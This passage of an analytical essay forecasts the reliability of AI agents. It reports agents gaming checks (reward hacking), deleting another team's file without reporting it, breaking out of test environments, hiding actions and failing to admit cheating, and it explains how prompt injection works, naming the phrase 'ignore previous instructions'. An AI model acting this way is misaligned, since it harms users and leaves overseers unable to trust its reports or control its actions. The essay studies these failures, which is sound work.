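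Searching for information and later stages of training have both reduced how often agents make things up, but this progress is harder to measure than progress on missing skills. In the Princeton study, newer agents were better calibrated, but on GAIA their confidence was no more useful than that of older agents for deciding which results to check.

### Hostile instructions

An agent that reads a web page or an email may follow instructions that someone has hidden in it. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of the page or email as one stream of text.

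Defences have improved. Marcus cited a 2025 study in which 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the most secure system. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attacks would succeed about 20% of the time. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests of AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch article, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the attacks differed, but the best models now seem much harder to fool.

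Even 2.3% isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. It corresponds to about 0.16% per attack, so an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 450 attempts.

Attackers also adapt, so a fix may not last. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that attackers could once simply order a model to ignore previous instructions, but now write long passages that gradually pass for legitimate context. Their skill varies widely. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in a November 2026 contest to make models misbehave, and only 1,179 of them succeeded at least once, for a total of 157,308 successes. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined expert could do. For now, the safest remedy is outside the model. For example, a company can bar an agent that reads strangers' emails from also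 making payments.

### Cheating and unauthorised actions

Agents sometimes pass the check on their work without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. They may also take actions their users plainly wouldn't allow. For a user, such behavior is another kind of unreliability, whatever happens inside the model.

Gray Swan measures it in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table shows results for some of the 20 models.

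| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are good evidence that capable agents don't have to cheat often. They are weaker evidence that developers' efforts reduce cheating, because Gray Swan measured how often the models cheated, not what developers had done to prevent it. Comparing models from the same company adds a little evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and the estimates are imprecise. Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells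 private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

Other tests also point to training as the cause. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). The older GPT-5.4 had done so in 14.1% (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*), so OpenAI's rate barely changed between those two versions. CyberScoop adds that cheating was unrelated to capability and that the researchers blamed training techniques. But with only five models, they could easily have missed a relation.

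Reinforcement learning teaches a model to cheat if cheating passes the check. The training that supplied so many missing skills has therefore probably created some of this misconduct, which would violate one of the conditions for Duane's law. Developers can respond by improving the checks or removing the training tasks that reward cheating. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a post from September 2026, says the company had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the data.

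Greater ability might reduce cheating too. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* describes experiments in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess and noughts and crosses against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest option. A better agent will have such an option more often, unless its users respond by giving it harder jobs.

But ability also increases the damage that cheating can do. In 2026, agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, which weaker agents could not have done. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that exploits are becoming more complex. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. If cheating becomes ten times rarer but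 the average case does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm grows tenfold.

### Marcus's case against the architecture

Marcus thinks that most of these failures have the same source. His argument goes:

1. Language models imitate the words people use when doing a task, without understanding what the words mean. They have no concept of what it is to delete a database.
2. Whether they make a blunder therefore depends on what they happen to imitate, which is why they invent facts, reason badly and fall for attacks.
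3. Agents take many steps, so these errors accumulate.
4. More data and computing power bring diminishing returns and won't supply the missing understanding.
5. Therefore reliable agents need a different design, one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules and has a detailed model of the world at its centre.

In January 2025 Marcus (2025) added that nobody could build reliable agents without solving hallucination, for which he saw no principled solution.

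A failure can come from a model's architecture. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't tell them apart and will get at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it learns from. Newer models don't have this problem because they can use the whole sentence.

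Marcus has no comparable proof for present models, and several of the errors he had in mind have become much rarer. Models miscount letters less often and, more importantly, accumulate fewer errors over long tasks, so agents now finish far longer software tasks than they did when he wrote. Models built on broadly the same technology also differ widely in how often they cheat or follow planted instructions, so architecture alone can't determine how often they fail.

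The work on hallucination also weakens his second premise. Kalai and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on the type of neural network that current models use. A model with a different design would also invent birthdays if it learned from the same text and its tests rewarded guessing. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which would prefer a fixable cause, but that doesn't affect the validity of the proof. The proof doesn't establish that better scoring would be enough to fix the problem.

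Marcus has a stronger case with failures that have become rarer but haven't disappeared. Models still answer a question correctly and then fail a near-copy of it, as one would expect if they imitate without understanding. Prompt injection is the failure most plausibly caused by the architecture, because the model has no separate channel for its user's instructions. Marcus also sets a much stricter standard than most users do. He would call an important public system "a mess" if attackers could beat it once in 100,000 attempts, and no model in Gray Swan's tests comes close to meeting that standard.

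His conclusion is also hard to test, because agents are no longer pure language models. They write and run programs, query databases and check results with ordinary software, all of which involve explicit symbols. If this is the combination he wants, developers have already started building it, and his argument gives little reason to expect a long delay. If it isn't, the progress since 2025 shows that agents can improve a great deal without the deeper integration he considers necessary. His argument is best read as a reason to doubt that present designs will reach very low failure rates, especially against attackers.

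### Signs that a failure can be fixed

The following signs are all encouraging, but each can mislead.

1. **People notice the failure when it happens.** Developers can't fix what they don't see. But they also fix visible failures first, so a falling count may mean that the remaining ones are better hidden. Asking the agent is a poor way to find them, since the models in the UK tests often failed to admit that they had cheated.

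2. **Someone has demonstrated the cause by experiment.** A plausible story isn't enough, as the fifty modifications to the Comet showed. Even a good experiment may not carry over to other work. An agent that cheats at chess because it is losing may delete a file for some other reason.

3. **The failure rate has fallen over several versions on the same test.** The developers may have fixed only the cases in the test. Suppose they collect 200 failures and show their engineers 100 of them. If the next version passes 95 of those but only 30 of the others, the fix mostly covers cases the engineers had seen, and users should expect an improvement closer to 30%.

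4. **Another developer's agents seldom fail this way.** This shows that a low rate is possible, but not that it comes without a cost elsewhere. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, yet they cheated more often than the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

5. **The agent makes fewer mistakes.** It may simply be doing less. A model that always answers "I don't know" never invents anything, so a tester should count completed jobs as well as errors. A fix can also depend on upkeep, as the rules of expert systems did, and stop working when the developers move on.

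6. **The fix still works in a new setting.** Testers can try only a few settings, and agents increasingly work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that plans to use agents in teams should therefore test them in teams, including some in which one member has already cheated.

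## Combining the evidence into a forecast

A forecaster who has a trend, some historical cases and a list of failures that developers may be able to fix still has to decide how much each should count. The calculation with Bayes' rule that showed how little early failure proves works for other evidence too. The forecaster starts with the odds that reliability will keep improving and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*:

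likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if reliability keeps improving ÷ chance of this evidence if it stalls

Evidence that is about as likely either way has a ratio near one and hardly moves the odds, however dramatic it is.

### Improvement or a stall

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses about a job. Either agents keep improving until they reach the reliability it requires, or they stall below that level. The forecaster starts at even odds. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.)

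The forecaster then learns that agents often fail today. Such failures are certain if agents are going to stall and about 95% likely if they are going to keep improving, since most technologies work badly at first. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the probability of continued improvement falls from 50% to 49%.

The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons is more informative because the 99% horizon depends heavily on it. If agents are going to stall at high success rates, this gap will probably widen first.

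| Gap over the next year | Chance if agents keep improving | Chance if they stall | Likelihood ratio | New probability of continued improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 25% | 5% | 5 | 83% |
| Stays about the same | 60% | 35% | 1.7 | 62% |
| Grows | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 19% |

Measurement errors weaken this evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to have an unusually wide gap until METR allowed for errors in the human times. If, with such errors, the gap appears to grow 40% of the time when agents are improving and 70% of the time when they are stalling, the likelihood ratio is 0.57 and the probability falls only to 35%.

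Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Agents now finish longer software tasks and more freelance projects, but much of both improvements comes from the same new models. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 50% forecast to 90%. If one repeats the other, the forecast should rise only to 75%.

### What the past cases add

The table applies the five questions for every comparison case to the main technologies discussed so far, with agents in the last row.

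| Technology | How often did it fail? | Was the rate falling? | Did people have remedies? | Who bore the cost? | Rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars, 1900 | 46% dropped out of a 1,060-mile trial | Probably | Yes, part by part | Owners, who could repair the car or have it towed | Horses | Adopted |
| Electric cabs, 1900 | Tyres and batteries wore out quickly | Hardly | Not for the battery | The cab company | Horses, petrol cars | Abandoned |
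| Steam cars, 1902 | About as often as petrol cars | Unclear | Not for their fuel use | Owners | Petrol cars | Abandoned |
| Mail planes, 1918–27 | More than 30 pilots died | Yes | Yes | Pilots; the mail could go by train | Trains | Adopted |
| Airships, 1930s | Rarely on one ship, disastrously on others | No | Helium for fire, none for storms | Passengers and crew | Aeroplanes, ships | Abandoned |
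| Speech recognition | 43% of words in 1995, 5% in 2017 | Yes, with a long pause | Only after a change of method | Users, who could try again | Typing, keypads | Adopted |
| MYCIN, 1979 | Most judges rejected 3 of 10 prescriptions | Nobody measured it in use | Yes, with difficulty | Patients | Doctors | Never used |
| XCON, 1980 | About 24% of orders | Yes | Yes, with growing upkeep | DEC, whose staff checked the diagrams | Human editors | Adopted |
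| Driverless taxis | No car finished the 2004 desert race | Yes | Yes, slowly | Passengers and other road users | Human drivers | Spreading |
| Agents, 2026 | The best missed 35% of requirements in Epoch AI's October test | Yes | For missing skills; only partly for cheating and hostile instructions | Depends on the job | People, ordinary programs | Open |

How often a technology failed did not predict whether it would succeed, as XCON and the steam car show. A falling failure rate and an available remedy were better predictors of success, and the strength of the competing technology also mattered.

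All five technologies that people adopted, or are adopting, had failure rates that were falling or probably falling. But five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The Comet would be a counterexample if it had its own row in the table, because engineers fixed it and it still lost to the Boeing 707. The table also covers only well-documented cases, and anyone filling it in already knows how each one turned out. The answers for agents are fairly good, but a likelihood ratio of two seems more reasonable than one of twenty. That would raise a 50% probability to 67%.

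### A worked forecast: refunds without a clerk

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to decide refund requests and pay the ones it approves, with nobody checking. The shop's figures are invented, and the main doubling times come from METR.

**Required reliability.** A clerk takes ten minutes per request and costs $5.50, including 50 cents for the clerk's own mistakes. The agent costs 50 cents. Of every 100 mistakes the agent makes, 99 cost $50 and one costs $40,000, because fraudsters find a trick that works and repeat it before anyone notices. The average loss is about $450, so the agent needs a success rate above

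1 − 5 ÷ 450 ≈ 98.9%

The shop tests the agent on 300 past requests in a copy of its systems, and the agent gets 282 right, or 94%. With a sample of this size, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 96%.

Nobody publishes a trend for how well agents handle refunds, so the forecaster uses METR's doubling times for software, which are 3.6 months for recent models and about seven months over the longer record. Agents could improve more slowly at refunds than at software, which is a reason to consider both doubling times.

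**Extrapolation.** If failures follow a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.7, each doubling of the horizon divides the failure rate on a short task by about 1.6 (2^0.7). Cutting that rate from 6% to 1.1% then takes 3.5 doublings, which is 13 months at the recent pace and 25 months at the slower one.

**Fixability.** In three of the 18 failures, the answer was not in the shop's records because the warehouse had never logged the returned goods, and a better model can't fix this. If 1% of requests are like this, the agent's other failures have to fall from 5% to 0.1%, which takes nearly eight doublings, or 28 to 55 months. If the true share is above 1.1%, the agent will never reach the target. The shop can avoid the problem by improving its records, which may reduce the agent's failures more than a year of model improvements would.

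**Adoption delay.** Testing need not take long, since about 270 consecutive successes would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the target. It will probably take much longer to connect the agent to the payment system and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. DEC's staff needed about a year before they could run XCON themselves, and the forecast includes the same delay for this agent.

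**Final range.** The weights below are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Scenario | Weight | Agent reaches 98.9% | Shop uses it | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons double every 2 months, records fixed | 15% | July 2027 | July 2028 | 15% |
| Every 3.6 months, records fixed | 25% | January 2028 | January 2029 | 40% |
| Every 7 months, records fixed | 20% | January 2029 | January 2030 | 60% |
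| Every 3.6 months, records not fixed | 10% | April 2029 | April 2030 | 70% |
| Every 7 months, records not fixed | 10% | July 2031 | July 2032 | 80% |
| Agents stall below 98.9% | 20% | – | – | – |

There is therefore a 60% chance that the shop hands its refunds over to an AI agent by January 2030. The median estimate is around that date, with a long tail of later dates. Doubling the weight on a stall in progress would lower the 60% to 45%.

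The shop can also change the job. Suppose an ordinary program limits how much the agent can pay out per day, so that the rare disaster costs $1,000 instead of $40,000. The average loss falls to about $60 and the required reliability to 92%. The agent may already meet this, in which case the shop could be using it by the end of 2027. In this example a payout limit brings the date forward by two years, whereas the difference between the two METR doubling times is worth only one. (The calculation counts only the shop's losses. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses might want a stricter standard.)

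### How earlier forecasts about agents turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few in case growth had sped up. By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The latest reports, of tasks that take about a working week, fall between her two guesses. If a working week is 40 hours, her January estimate was too low by three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress, and her correction may have been too large.

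Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had corrected his forecast in the other direction. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He thought horizons might reach eight hours by that summer, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered the chance to 15% and predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about every 100 to 120 days. The 15% forecast can't be scored until 2029, but he was too quick to conclude from eight months of data that growth would stay moderate.

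Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI could automate its own development and far surpass people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The 80% time horizon kept up with the forecasters' model but not with their published graph, which contained an error. The scenario also correctly predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice.

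One of their least accurate predictions was how much AI would speed up AI research. The actual speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, according to Second Thoughts. Yet by November 2026 they judged AI's contribution to the pace of progress to be five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures are not identical, but the change shows that a forecast's grade after one year is a poor guide to its grade the next year.

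Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents were "cognitively lacking" and that fixing their problems would take about a decade (Coacci 2025). In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). The two remarks concern different kinds of agent. Karpathy had defined an agent in the first as something like an employee or intern one would hire (Willison 2025), and a programmer who supervises a coding agent needs much less than that. He was wrong about how soon agents would become useful for programming, but his forecast of a decade for a dependable digital employee could still prove right. He had probably relied too much on his experience with self-driving cars. Ojha, in *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God*, reports that Karpathy expected agents to follow the same "march of nines".

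Gary Marcus was right that agents would remain unreliable through 2025. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he also gave only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, which was a good forecast. But he was wrong to expect that errors would keep research agents in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. By November 2026, OpenAI's researchers were already delegating hours of work to agents that still made errors.

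His calculation against the scenario is also faulty. He supposed that it needed eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied them:

0.05^8 ≈ 0.00000000004

But the events are connected, since an AI that is excellent at research makes later breakthroughs more likely. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.5^7, or about 0.0004. That is ten million times larger than if each had an independent 5% chance. Multiplying also gives the chance of only one detailed story, and AI could automate research in other ways.

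### Two schools of forecasting

On 10 November 2026 two groups published very different forecasts of AI progress. One was the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

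Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

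These methods rely heavily on evidence from the same few months at the same company, so they are less independent than they seem. A result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence against the model, and the group has not yet worked out where it went wrong. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because much of the information it relied on most is redacted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) shares the group's alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

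Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, present the other view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised their work around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects.

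The two schools agree on more than this suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, members of both said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029. The AI Futures Project's new forecast, made about a year later, is hard to reconcile with this second point.

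They part on four assumptions:

- **Whether skill at checkable work carries over to open-ended work.** One of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations assumes that AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, will keep improving at the recent rate. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote in their first tests. Those rejections show that agents were not good enough, but not how fast they are improving.

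- **Whether automated research feeds on itself.** The AI Futures Project expects better AI to produce still better AI at an increasing pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of other things, such as data from the real world, to limit this. METR's report favours the AI Futures Project here, since it found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

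- **Whether developers can achieve reliability in the laboratory.** Narayanan and Kapoor think the most general AI will have to learn from real use, as XCON's maintainers and Waymo did. The recent growth in time horizons is evidence against a strong version of this view, because new models have removed many failures that nobody had diagnosed in the field.

- **How quickly ability changes the economy.** A research company can run ten experiments and discard nine bad ones, so it can use an AI that often fails. A shop can't discard nine bad refunds. A superhuman researcher could therefore exist in 2027 while clerks still handle refunds in 2029. The AI Futures Project would reply that such a researcher would soon make agents reliable enough for refunds too.

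The AI Futures Project should change its mind if METR repeats its investigation in late 2027 and finds that AI still speeds up progress by only about 1.7 times. That would mean the acceleration had stopped growing when the project's forecast requires it to grow quickly. The project should also change its mind if expert reviewers are still rejecting agents' papers at the end of that year.

Narayanan and Kapoor should move towards the AI Futures Project's view if reviewers who don't know the author start accepting those papers, or if, well before 2029, a general-purpose agent correctly books 299 flights in a row on websites nobody has prepared for it. That many bookings without an error would show a success rate of at least 99%. Narayanan (2026) already says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds only until a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.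 A sustained acceleration at several companies, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, would suggest that this break had begun.

Another database deleted by an agent or another record benchmark score should change the forecast very little. In the joint essay, both schools expected agents to keep failing at simple tasks and to reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so the likelihood ratio for either observation is close to one.
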